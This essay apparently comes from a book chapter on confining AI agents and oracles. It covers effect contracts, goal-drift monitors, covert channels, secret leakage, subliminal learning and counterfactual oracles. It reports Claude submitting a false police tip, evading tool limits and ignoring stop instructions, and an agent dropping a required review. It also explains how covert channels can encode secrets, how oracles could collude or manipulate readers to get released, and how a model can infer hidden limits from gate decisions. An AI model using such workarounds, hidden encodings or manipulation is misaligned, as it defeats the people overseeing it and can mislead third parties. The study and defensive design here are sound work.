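Filling in a web form to see what happens is especially hard to classify as planning or acting, because an agent often can't find out what a form does without submitting it. The text usually stays in the browser until the agent submits the form and the site's operator receives it, although some pages send the text earlier, as the agent types.

In October 2026 Anthropic described Claude doing this, and several related things, on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories:

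- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Even the last of these, a workaround for reading, probably left something behind, since a link-shortening service stores a new link for each address it shortens.

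Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a police tip form. It submitted a message saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the site contained no description. Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but they did not ban submitting an ordinary form.

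Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They had not known about it until Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had identified had minimal impact, but switched off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

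These examples were selected, so they can't show how often an exploring agent changes something by accident. They do show that relying on the agent's own restraint is a poor way to keep it from using a form it is only meant to try. In a separate case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

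The wording of the instructions in the police case was also a weakness. The instructions mostly listed kinds of operation, such as logging in and buying, and did not mention submitting a form. A rule about the outcome, such as "send nothing to anyone outside the test", would have covered the tip form and every other web form, but something other than Claude would still have had to enforce it.

### Checking effects instead of tools

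Wei and Xiong propose that gates apply rules about the outcome of a call and give less weight to which tool the agent uses. Most systems grant permissions by interface, so an agent is either allowed to use the email tool or not. But permission to send email doesn't limit what the agent sends or to whom. Similarly, a single call to a web service can make a purchase, and a single page request can leak confidential data in its URL.

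In their model, an effect has four parts: an action, such as reading, disclosing, writing or spending; the resource it concerns; the recipients, if any; and a size, if it has one. Disclosing information therefore counts as an effect, just as spending money does. Before the agent plans, its user or employer issues a grant containing a set *C* of permitted effects. Each possible call *c* has an effect contract κ(*c*), a signed list of everything the call could cause, which errs toward listing too many effects. The gate allows the call only if every effect in κ(*c*) is also in *C*, and it checks again just before execution in case the tool or the plan has changed.

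Suppose the company lets the agent disclose its order volumes to Norpack and spend up to $5,000 there. Emailing the volumes to Norpack has the contract {disclose(volumes → Norpack)}, which is within the grant. The gate blocks the agent from emailing them to a rival with the same tool, because that call has the contract {disclose(volumes → rival)}, which the grant doesn't cover. A web search counts as a disclosure of the query to the search company, so the company can permit searches containing product names but forbid those containing volumes.

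The guarantee is that every effect that occurs lies in *C*. It holds if every contract is complete, meaning that κ(*c*) includes everything the call *c* actually causes, and if every effect crosses a checkpoint that applies the test. Any effect that occurs then belongs to the contract of a call the gate allowed, and the gate allows only calls whose contracts lie inside *C*. Text planted in a supplier's letter cannot widen the grant, because grants and contracts arrive signed on a separate channel, but it can still influence which permitted effects occur. For example, if the grant names two suppliers who may see the volumes, the planted text may determine which of them does.

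As Wei and Xiong acknowledge, all the difficulty lies in the assumptions. Nobody can directly determine what an outside company's service does, so its contract has to be based on the provider's description, code analysis and observed behaviour. If the contract omits an effect, the guarantee fails without any visible sign. Wei and Xiong specify the design but don't measure it in operation, and current security practice is not promising. They cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in which about 41% exposed tools with no authentication.

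Under Wei and Xiong's rules, the gate refuses any call whose effect contract is unknown, and a randomly selected web page has no contract. The gate would therefore have blocked the false tip submitted through the police form. It would also have blocked almost everything else in that exercise, since trying out tasks on arbitrary pages means making calls whose effects nobody has listed. The proposal turns a hidden risk into an obvious loss of usefulness without making this kind of exploration safe. That is still an improvement, because the company can then decide which sites are worth writing contracts for.

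Contracts also cover only what software does. They can include the data a service forwards and the records it changes elsewhere, but not what Norpack's sales manager will do on learning that the company is looking around. Wei and Xiong exclude hidden channels from their guarantees, as well as the recall of information already delivered, which they regard as physically impossible. So if the gate treats disclosure as an effect, it has to allow or block the email before it goes out, and the consequences of disclosure depend on people whom no contract binds.

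### A plan determines the authority it needs

Even with perfect contracts, the system has already made part of the decision by the time a call reaches the gate. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records and deliver it to a named recipient. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted analysis service. Both plans produce the report, but the second shows the records to another company.

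Engineers usually limit a program by the principle of least privilege, which grants only the permissions its task requires. Under this principle, the hosted plan gets permission to read the records, send them to the service and deliver the result, because it would fail without any one of these. Yet these permissions are broader than the task required, since the local plan could have completed it without disclosing the records. Wei and Xiong conclude that least privilege has to apply to the choice of plan as well as to the individual calls.

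If the permissions follow from the plan, leaving planning free in effect lets the untrusted planner choose its own permissions. MiniScope, a system included in Zhou and Zhang's survey, selects permissions to cover a plan the agent proposes, so those permissions can be no narrower than the plan requires. A planner influenced by an attacker can therefore get permission for the disclosure by choosing a plan that requires it, without requesting anything that looks unnecessary.

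A gate that checks whether this plan needs this step will therefore find that it does. It would have to check whether some other plan could do the job without the step, which takes the kind of planning ability the company put in the untrusted part. The alternative is to fix the grant before the plan exists, as Wei and Xiong do, and make the planner work inside it. For the purchasing agent, the company decides at the outset whether anyone outside may see its order volumes. If it decides that no one may, and the agent finds that a price-comparison service would save $30,000 a year, the agent has to ask the company for permission to use it.

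That arrangement keeps the decision with the company but leads to more approval requests. Another system in the survey, Prudentia, tries to reduce them by giving the planner the policies and data labels in advance, so it looks for plans that need fewer approvals. This seems sensible, but it is a mild form of guiding the reasoning, which the original principle was supposed to make unnecessary. The gate can still refuse if the guidance fails.

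Plans also change halfway through, and the required authority changes with them. Zhu and Wang's main example is an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the software, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but only once someone has reviewed that version. In the acceptable run, the agent selects the new version, adds the review as a subgoal, and then switches the traffic. In the other run, it replaces its original goal with the easier one of getting the site to respond, drops the review, and takes the same final action.

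A monitor that remembers earlier actions can catch this at the last step, while Zhu and Wang's system catches it when the agent proposes the new goal. The agent needs authorization to create a subgoal, replace one or hand one to another agent, and it must show that the approved task already permitted everything the new goal could lead to. In 48 test cases where the agent's goals had drifted, the system let through no forbidden outcomes, and it completed all 48 legitimate counterparts. A strong comparison monitor, which checked past actions and proposed continuations, blocked every forbidden sequence of actions but let 11 cases through in full. In those cases the violation lay elsewhere, for instance in the resources the agent was using or in outdated information.

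The tests covered small domains in which designers had listed every relevant state and effect beforehand, and the agent had to submit its goals in a fixed format. This design leaves the agent's private reasoning free but restricts its working plan. That tradeoff is reasonable for deployments and refunds, but a purchasing strategy would be hard to express in a vocabulary defined before anyone knew what the strategy was.

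### Why hard tasks bring the planner back

All of this would matter less if the agent finished planning before execution began. The finance manager could then read the complete plan, and simple software could carry it out with the planner switched off. But Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority, because it may discover a resource or choose a different tool only after seeing an intermediate result. A stronger argument, from a 2022 discussion among AI alignment researchers, is that hard enough tasks cannot be planned completely in advance.

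The argument concerns an oracle, which can only answer questions. Someone asks it for a plan to do something difficult, such as developing a cure for cancer. It can respond in four ways:

- It reports that it has found no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It produces a plan in which one step is to run a reasoner, meaning a system that interprets results as they come in and decides what to do next.
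- It asks for live observations and answers each one with a single next action, which the user cannot evaluate in isolation.

The oracle is no use if it finds no plan or runs out of resources. If its plan involves running a reasoner, people now have to make sure that the reasoner is safe, and confining the oracle doesn't help them do that. If it gives step-by-step advice based on live observations, it is steering events as an agent would, and calling it an oracle makes its users feel safer without reducing the risk.

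One of these outcomes is likely because so many things can happen. Suppose a project has 20 steps and each can turn out in three ways that call for different responses. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories. A plan with one line for each, at 50 lines to the page, would fill about 70 million pages. A surprising experimental result may also require scientists to rethink what they are studying, and a complete plan would have to contain that rethinking for every possible surprise, including the billions that never happen. Running a reasoner takes much less work, because it has to process only the results that actually arrive.

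The participants in that discussion tested the idea on chess, which is far simpler than most of the world. They asked whether an oracle could write instructions, before the game, that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One approach is to find a line of play in which his replies are nearly forced. If he makes the expected reply 98% of the time at each of 40 moves, the whole line holds with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, and the beginner needs other prepared lines for the rest. Real openings are much less predictable. One participant followed a well-known opening through six replies, taking the most common at each point, with frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%. The probability of all six is 20%, with most of the game still to play. An opponent who suspected a script could also escape it by making one odd move.

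Others replied that a plan does not need to list positions. Chess teachers give general advice, such as capturing towards the centre and not moving the pawns around the king, and each piece of advice covers an enormous number of positions. A good coach could probably write instructions that would let someone beat a particular weak player at least once. An oracle might do far better by finding concepts that no human teacher has thought of, each of which makes many positions easy to judge. People have put far less effort into explaining chess than into playing it, so the quality of existing chess books is weak evidence about how good one could be.

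The arithmetic supports this reply for some tasks. The figure of 3.5 billion comes from counting every history as different. If only the number of steps that went each way matters, not their order, the 20 steps can end in just 231 distinct situations. A single instruction can sometimes cover all of them. If the purchasing agent has to ask 20 suppliers for a quote, and each may quote lower than Norpack, quote higher or not answer, then "ask them all and take the lowest quote" is a complete plan.

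General advice also needs someone able to apply it. A beginner who doesn't notice a possible capture can't follow the advice to capture towards the centre, and choosing between conflicting principles takes practice. The person who made the original argument accepted that plans can be compressed to some extent without a full reasoner, and that a vast amount of rapid trial and error might cure cancer. But a compact plan leaves thinking to be done during execution. The planner can stay switched off if a skilled person does that thinking, but if another AI system does it, the same safety question applies to that system.

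Compact plans therefore suit tasks in which the same response is right for many different sequences of events, nobody is trying to disrupt the plan, and whoever carries it out knows the work. Examples are an annual comparison of suppliers' prices, a data migration with a tested procedure, and most routine maintenance. Compact plans work poorly for negotiation, because the other side reacts to each move, and for research, because the results change the question being studied.

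For tasks of that second sort, the planner has to keep running and needs fresh observations to be useful. It gets them through searches, queries and trial submissions, some of which are already execution. The gate then has to judge these actions one at a time, without a finished plan to compare them with. Before a negotiation with Norpack, the company can approve a highest price and a list of facts the agent may disclose, but it can't approve the sequence of offers, because most of them will depend on Norpack's answers.

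## What an answer can reveal when the system does nothing else

The company could avoid most of the trouble with searches, web forms and saved notes by taking away the agent's tools. The system would then receive a question and some documents, return text, and stop. Its answer would be a pure output, meaning that the system does nothing else to the world. The term comes from programming, where a pure function returns a value that depends only on its inputs and has no side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message.

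Purity restricts what the system does, but not what a reader can learn from its output. A function that takes the highest price the company would pay is pure whether it returns only the last digit or the whole price. If the finance manager asks an agent without tools to draft an email to Norpack and then sends the draft, the agent has only returned text, but Norpack may still learn something from it that the company wanted to keep private. Leakage is information that an output conveys beyond what its users intended.

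### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without it passing the data to the program's owner. Today, for example, a company might rent a program to audit its invoices. The company can use wrong results as evidence in a complaint about a bad audit, but it usually has no sign that the program has leaked its data.

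Some of the escape routes on Lampson's list are obvious: the program can write the data to a file, send a message, or store the data until its owner next calls it. Others are harder to spot. The program can open and close a file at agreed moments while the owner's program keeps testing whether the file is free, and each test passes one bit even if nobody writes anything in the file. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which another program on the machine can detect as a change in speed. Lampson called this last sort of path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information at all. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add the term timing channel for a path that carries information through the timing of events. Unlike a mathematical function, a language model takes time to return its answer, so someone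 can measure the delay even when the answer counts as a pure output.

Lampson first required a confined program to keep nothing between calls, which makes it close to a pure function. Banning it from calling any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he considered this quite impractical because programs constantly need the operating system, and even innocuous requests to it can carry signals. He instead proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into each remaining channel. The program's bill is one such channel, since the program's owner has to see it. Under masking, the customer calculates the bill from published rates, and the service can only accept or reject the job. For covert channels, the operating system might slow the program down or add pointless disk operations. If that is too inefficient, the customer can tolerate limited leakage.

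Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right bill in advance. It can't work for a plan, because a company that could work out the agent's entire answer beforehand would have no reason to ask for it.

### A perfectly sealed system

A philosophical argument from 2010 has a similar conclusion about AI systems more capable than people. It concerns a proposal to build such systems inside a virtual world that nothing could leak out of, and to study them there before deciding whether to give them access to the real one. But to be useful, or even interesting, a system must have some effect on people. They must at least observe it, which lets information out. A truly leakproof system is therefore impossible, or at least pointless.

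The argument also covers information that leaks in. A system that knows a lot about people could work out how to get them to open the seal, so its designers would have to hide almost everything about themselves, including clues in the design of the virtual world. By this argument, confinement would almost certainly fail for systems far beyond human ability, but early systems should still be kept behind imperfect seals because that is safer than giving them physical bodies.

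The central step is hard to dispute, but it counts any information that gets out as a leak. If the finance manager asks whether Norpack's quote is below last year's and the system answers yes, the manager has received exactly the information requested. A designer needs to know how much information the answer could carry beyond what was requested.

### How much an answer can carry

A choice among *N* possible outputs carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the system may also decline to answer, there are three possible outputs and the limit rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A decimal digit carries up to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

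Free text can reveal far more. Suppose an email has 20 places where either of two wordings, such as "begin" or "start", would seem natural. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions of the email, enough to give each number from 000000 to 999999 its own version. A reader who knew which wording stood for 0 and which for 1 could recover a six-digit number from the email. A page of ordinary prose has many more than 20 such places.

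Short answers add up in the same way. Someone can find a company's budget of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar with 20 yes-or-no questions, by first asking whether it is above $500,000 and then halving the remaining range each time. The limit that matters is therefore the one on the total information in all the answers one reader can collect.

These figures are upper limits, reached only if something chooses the outputs to carry a message and the reader knows the code. An ordinary email might reveal almost nothing about the budget, and arithmetic alone can't determine how much it reveals.

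### Secrets that show in ordinary answers

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether secrets leak into a model's replies when nobody has arranged a code. The researchers put a random number in the instructions of eight commercial models and told each model never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then made ordinary requests, such as for a list of 20 random numbers, and trained a separate model, the decoder, to guess the secret from the replies. They trained the decoder on replies that each model gave while holding secrets they had chosen.

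The decoder recovered every two-digit test secret from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in ten thousand tries. For eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of the individual digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance. These are the best results from many combinations of request and decoder, so a typical request leaked less. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four digits or more.

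Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is that the models avoid the number they are protecting. Suppose the secret is 47 and the model lists 500 random numbers from 00 to 99, each equally likely. The probability that a given number never appears is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so if 47 is missing, that is a strong clue that it is the secret. Real models don't choose evenly, so the decoder first has to learn which numbers each model tends to choose.

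Several results support this explanation. When the instructions contained other numbers of the same length that were not marked as secret, the decoder could not recover them. Models that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although this mostly reflects the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Firmer instructions increased leakage in most of the leaky models. When a single line asked Claude Opus 4.6 to keep the number private, the decoder got 5% of the digits right, which is below chance. A long formal policy forbidding disclosure in any form raised this to 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording.

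Lists of numbers as long as the secret leaked the most, while open-ended prose revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. Prose can still leak shorter secrets, however. In a separate test with one-digit secrets and 178 requests from real users, the researchers deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. The decoder still identified the secret 61% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, using features of the remaining text, and 41% of the time on GPT-5.4, using only the length of the replies.

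They also tried to detect personal facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages for one fictional user with a random selection of facts about that user in its context, and the decoder had to determine which facts were there. In one case it correctly inferred that the context mentioned two books on adoption, although the email was about productivity at work and didn't refer to them. The overall effect was modest. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the decoder detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with 8% for a language model that looked for facts stated in the text. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* also reports that ordinary replies reveal hidden context without repeating it, with success rates of up to 80% on models that handle both images and text.

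Reading secrets this way requires a decoder given the secret's length, instructions that single out the value to protect, and thousands of replies from the same model to train the decoder. An assistant that has an access code in its instructions and answers unlimited questions from strangers is much more exposed than the purchasing agent, whose single email gives a supplier very little to decode.

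### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

The reader of an output can also be another AI system. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything else and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it started naming the owl as its favourite animal.

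van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 replies. A student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour him, and in about 0.06% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher. A statistical test that tried to tell a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, so a filter looking for suspicious numbers would have had almost nothing to find.

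The effect is uneven. Students trained on chess moves picked up the preferences less strongly, and some became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same base model, meaning the same trained network before either receives its special instruction or training. Later experiments have found some transfer between different base models, but it is weak.

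Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of additional weights. The rank sets how many independent directions the change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% without that instruction.

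Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected the first of these findings in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained across its whole network. The whole-network student could also pick up the preference, but it needed far more data. Other methods that limit how much training changes a network also strengthened the effect. So "artifact" seems too dismissive, although subliminal learning is still an unreliable way to pass anything on because it depends on the opening instruction.

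Each teacher in these experiments produced only pure outputs, and the change happened because somebody trained another model on them. A person could read all 10,000 replies and learn nothing about owls, so how much an output reveals depends on what its reader has in common with its source. A company that trains a new purchasing model on the old one's records may therefore copy more than the purchasing decisions, particularly if both models share a base model.

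### The limit on being both useful and discreet

Restricting each answer may not stop people from learning something dangerous, because they can combine answers that are harmless on their own. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) worked out what ruling this out would require and what honest users would lose.

One measure of leakage is how much an answer increases a reader's confidence in a conclusion the reader isn't supposed to reach. If that confidence is *p* before the answer and *p′* afterwards, the leakage is *p′* log(*p′*/*p*). Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 10% chance the company's maximum price is $15, and an answer raises this to 90%. The leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts for a hundredth as much, because the supplier still doesn't believe the maximum is $15.

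Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single answer below ε, whatever the reader asks and already believes. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from *k* answers is then at most *k*ε plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. In the simplest case that term is zero, so to guarantee an expected leakage of less than one bit over 100 answers, the company would have to limit the expected leakage of each answer to a hundredth of a bit.

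The second theorem concerns what an honest user can learn from one answer under such a safeguard. That amount is at most

ε + *H* + *C*

where *H* is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the forbidden answer were already known, and *C* is how much the system's answer raises a reader's confidence in permitted conclusions. The bound uses whichever forbidden question and reader make *H* + *C* smallest.

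Suppose the company's maximum price is the forbidden answer. Knowing the maximum wouldn't help an employee work out when the warehouse opens, so *H* is large and an employee who asks about opening time loses nothing. A new buyer who needs the maximum in order to negotiate is honestly asking the forbidden question, so *H* is zero. The buyer learns at most ε, which is close to zero, unless the answer makes its reader more confident of some permitted conclusion.

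The theorem assumes a safeguard that treats everyone alike. If the company can verify that the person asking is its own buyer, it can give the buyer the number and refuse everyone else. A public system that can't check who is asking, or why, can't do this. The theorem also measures usefulness only as information gained, so it doesn't cover someone who wants a long list put in order. Nobody knows how to calculate ε for a real language model across every possible question and reader, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that a trade-off exists than as a guide to setting one.

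### What the remedies cost

Restricting the agent to very short answers limits what it can reveal when it gives few of them. If the company asks once a quarter which of three suppliers to use, each reply carries at most 1.58 bits, and a year's replies carry at most about 6.3. A four-digit price takes 13.3 bits, so the answers alone could not convey the whole price until the third year. But the company gets no explanation or plan, and can check the recommendation only by doing the analysis again.

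Shortening answers limits the information they can transmit much less when there are many of them. Sequences of single digits transmitted preferences better than sequences of three-digit numbers, the opposite of what Van der Weijden and colleagues expected. With up to ten numbers in each of 10,000 replies, the three-digit version could carry about a million bits and the one-digit version about 330,000. Restricting replies to single digits was unlikely to prevent transmission, because picking out one of ten animals takes only 3.3 bits. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that using fewer symbols may also concentrate the signal.

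A fixed format limits what the agent can vary. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill would carry "a few bits or tens of bits", and a payment falls in the same range. If the agent chooses among 50 approved suppliers, whole-dollar amounts up to $5,000 and 30 possible dates, each payment can carry almost 23 bits, more than the email with 20 interchangeable wordings. The company can apply Lampson's masking by having ordinary software copy the amount from the invoice and set the date by a rule. The agent then chooses only the supplier, which carries 5.6 bits, but it can't pay early to get a discount or withhold part of a disputed bill.

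A format that can carry little information can still leak more than one that can carry a lot. In the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, plain lists of numbers leaked far more than paragraphs of prose, because the lists showed directly which number the model was avoiding. Before trusting a format, the company would have to test what people can recover from it, as well as count the bits it can carry.

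Keeping the secret out of the planner's context is the most reliable of these remedies, because an answer can't depend on a value that the system never received and can't work out from its other data. Fairoze and colleagues suggest another option, which is training a model to give the same answers whatever the protected value is. They think this could be done for a small, well-defined set of secrets, but it is unclear how to do it for secrets in ordinary language.

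Withholding the secret does the most harm when the task depends on it. A purchasing agent that doesn't know the company's maximum price can compare quotes well, but it will negotiate badly. The company could leave the maximum with the gate and have it block any offer that is too high. Each decision to allow or block an offer then gives the agent up to one bit about the maximum, and ten well-chosen offers could be enough to find it among a thousand possible prices. The maximum is then in the agent's context, and its later emails to Norpack can depend on it. The company can prevent this by limiting how many offers the agent may try, but a long negotiation may need more offers than the limit allows.

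## Advice chosen for its effect on the reader

An answer that reveals no secrets can still change events, because people read it and act. If a purchasing agent forecasts a shortage of packaging film, the company stocks up, and if enough companies get the same forecast, their buying causes the shortage. Any useful answer influences what people do. This becomes a safety problem when the system chooses its answer partly for what readers will do with it, because it can then use them to do what a gate on its actions would have stopped it from doing directly.

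### Predictions that make themselves true

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. If developers reward an oracle for accurate predictions, a prediction that causes an event gets the same reward as one that merely foresees it. For example, if investors trust the oracle, its forecast of rising share prices can be self-fulfilling, because it can lead them to buy, which raises prices. Even when no prediction is exactly self-fulfilling, the same reward favours answers that make the world easier to predict.

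*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the oracle's predictions, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. If people do see them, each company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. If the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. The only accurate prediction is 10.5, the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would therefore learn to answer 10.5, which would raise the company's profit by 75%.

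Only one answer is self-fulfilling here, but there can be several. Suppose a supplier's customers will all leave if a trusted oracle predicts bankruptcy, and all stay if it predicts survival. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that is better for people.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it, after which it would receive the highest reward available. Rewards for correct answers cannot outweigh that. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also its incentive to answer well.

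Their counterfactual oracle keeps the second incentive by rewarding only answers that nobody reads:

1. The users ask about a quantity *F* that software can measure later, such as the price of film on 1 March.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does with some small probability.
4. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic scorer waits until *F* is known and then pays the oracle a reward *S*(*F*, *o*).
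5. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do the users read the answer.

The reward is therefore *R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it did not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)². Its expected value is −Var(*F*) − (𝔼[*F*] − *o*)². The answer affects only the second term, which is at its best, zero, when *o* = 𝔼[*F*]. Since *I* removes every case in which people read the answer, the oracle does best by giving

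*o* = 𝔼[*F* | erased],

its expectation of *F* in a world where nobody has seen its answer. A manipulative answer could affect people only in cases where the reward is zero anyway.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on the 26 companies. Its error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on published ones. For the company in the example, it correctly predicts earnings of 6 if nobody reads the prediction, but the company earns 7.8 once the prediction is published. Users have to remember that the forecast leaves out its own effect.

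That makes the design well suited to warnings. Suppose the company asks how many rolls of film it will be short next month, and the truth is 200 if it does nothing. If an oracle scored on answers that people read says 200, the company orders 200 rolls and the shortage never happens, so the answer is wrong. If it says zero, the company orders nothing and runs out, so that answer is wrong too. The counterfactual oracle answers 200, the company orders the film, and the forecast turns out false, as the company wanted. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

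The design works less well for plans. Scoring requires a precise question and a real outcome, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the device erases the answer. A plan would likewise have to be carried out before it could be scored, but nobody can carry out a plan that nobody has read. Software could carry it out automatically in the erased cases, but then the oracle's output would be controlling actions again.

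The design also requires that users not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle's best answer depends on what people will do after reading the second's. The scorer also has to be secure, because in the erased cases an oracle could gain by corrupting it. A participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* asks how to build a scorer and a container that could withstand a superintelligence, and the discussion does not settle this.

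Holtman's variant avoids throwing real answers away. The system learns a model of the actual world, then plans in an altered copy where people always see a blank screen. It selects the answer that best predicts events in that copy and shows it to real users. The system still has no incentive to influence them, because nobody in the copy reads its answers.

This approach requires the system to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without ever having observed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures provide that data. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have left them equally uninformed about this one. The approach also needs a planner with a world model that engineers can edit to include the blank screen, and a language model that produces its answer directly has no obvious place to make that edit.

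### Choosing from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read the answer, but what it can be is restricted. The users draw up a list of permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead to the oracle's release. They might instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Like the limits on channel capacity, both methods protect users by limiting how much the system can vary its output.

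The reward can depend on anything that happens after the answer. If the question is which stock on a list will do best next week, a suitable reward is

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of stocks and *r*(*o*) is the rank that the chosen stock achieves. With five stocks, naming the best one earns 1, naming the second best earns 0.75 and naming the worst earns 0. The reward must cover only the current answer. An oracle rewarded over a long series could give answers that are harmless one at a time but together lead people to release it.

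Using several oracles together raises the same problem. Suppose the users consider any 5-bit message safe. That allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. But nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and two oracles that both gain from a release could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the users to verify and reward each part before asking for the next.

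*Contest*, an invitation to propose good questions for oracles, notes that a low-bandwidth answer is still self-confirming, although a short list leaves less room for manipulation. The safest questions are those where reading the answer doesn't affect the outcome. A question is also safe enough if the best answer is the same whether people read it or the oracle stays silent, a condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke call top answer preserving. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely answer true by giving it.

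The two designs suit different questions, as these examples from the purchasing company show.

| What the company asks | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What will film cost on 1 March? | Suitable, because software can look up the price | Suitable with a list of price bands, if the company buys too little to move the price |
| How many rolls short will we be next month? | Suitable, as a warning of what happens if nobody acts | Unsuitable, because acting on the answer makes it wrong |
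| Which of these small suppliers will grow most? | Suitable, as a forecast without the company's influence | Unsuitable, because an order from the company could make any answer right |
| Which of these suppliers should we try? | Unsuitable, unless software arranges a trial after an erasure | Suitable, if the company also tries one at random and compares them |

The last row adapts Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion for choosing research projects. The users fund the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle based on how much better its project does. They can judge this entirely subjectively, which allows questions that nobody could specify in advance. The company could have an oracle choose among plans this way, but its staff would have to write the plans first, and the company wanted an AI planner largely to find plans they would not have thought of.

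### Advice conditioned on acceptance

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes between optimising open-ended advice to produce a result and optimising it to produce a result given that the client accepts it. Refused advice produces nothing, so a system that optimises only for the result has an incentive to get its advice accepted, and can be expected to distort the costs and risks to do so.

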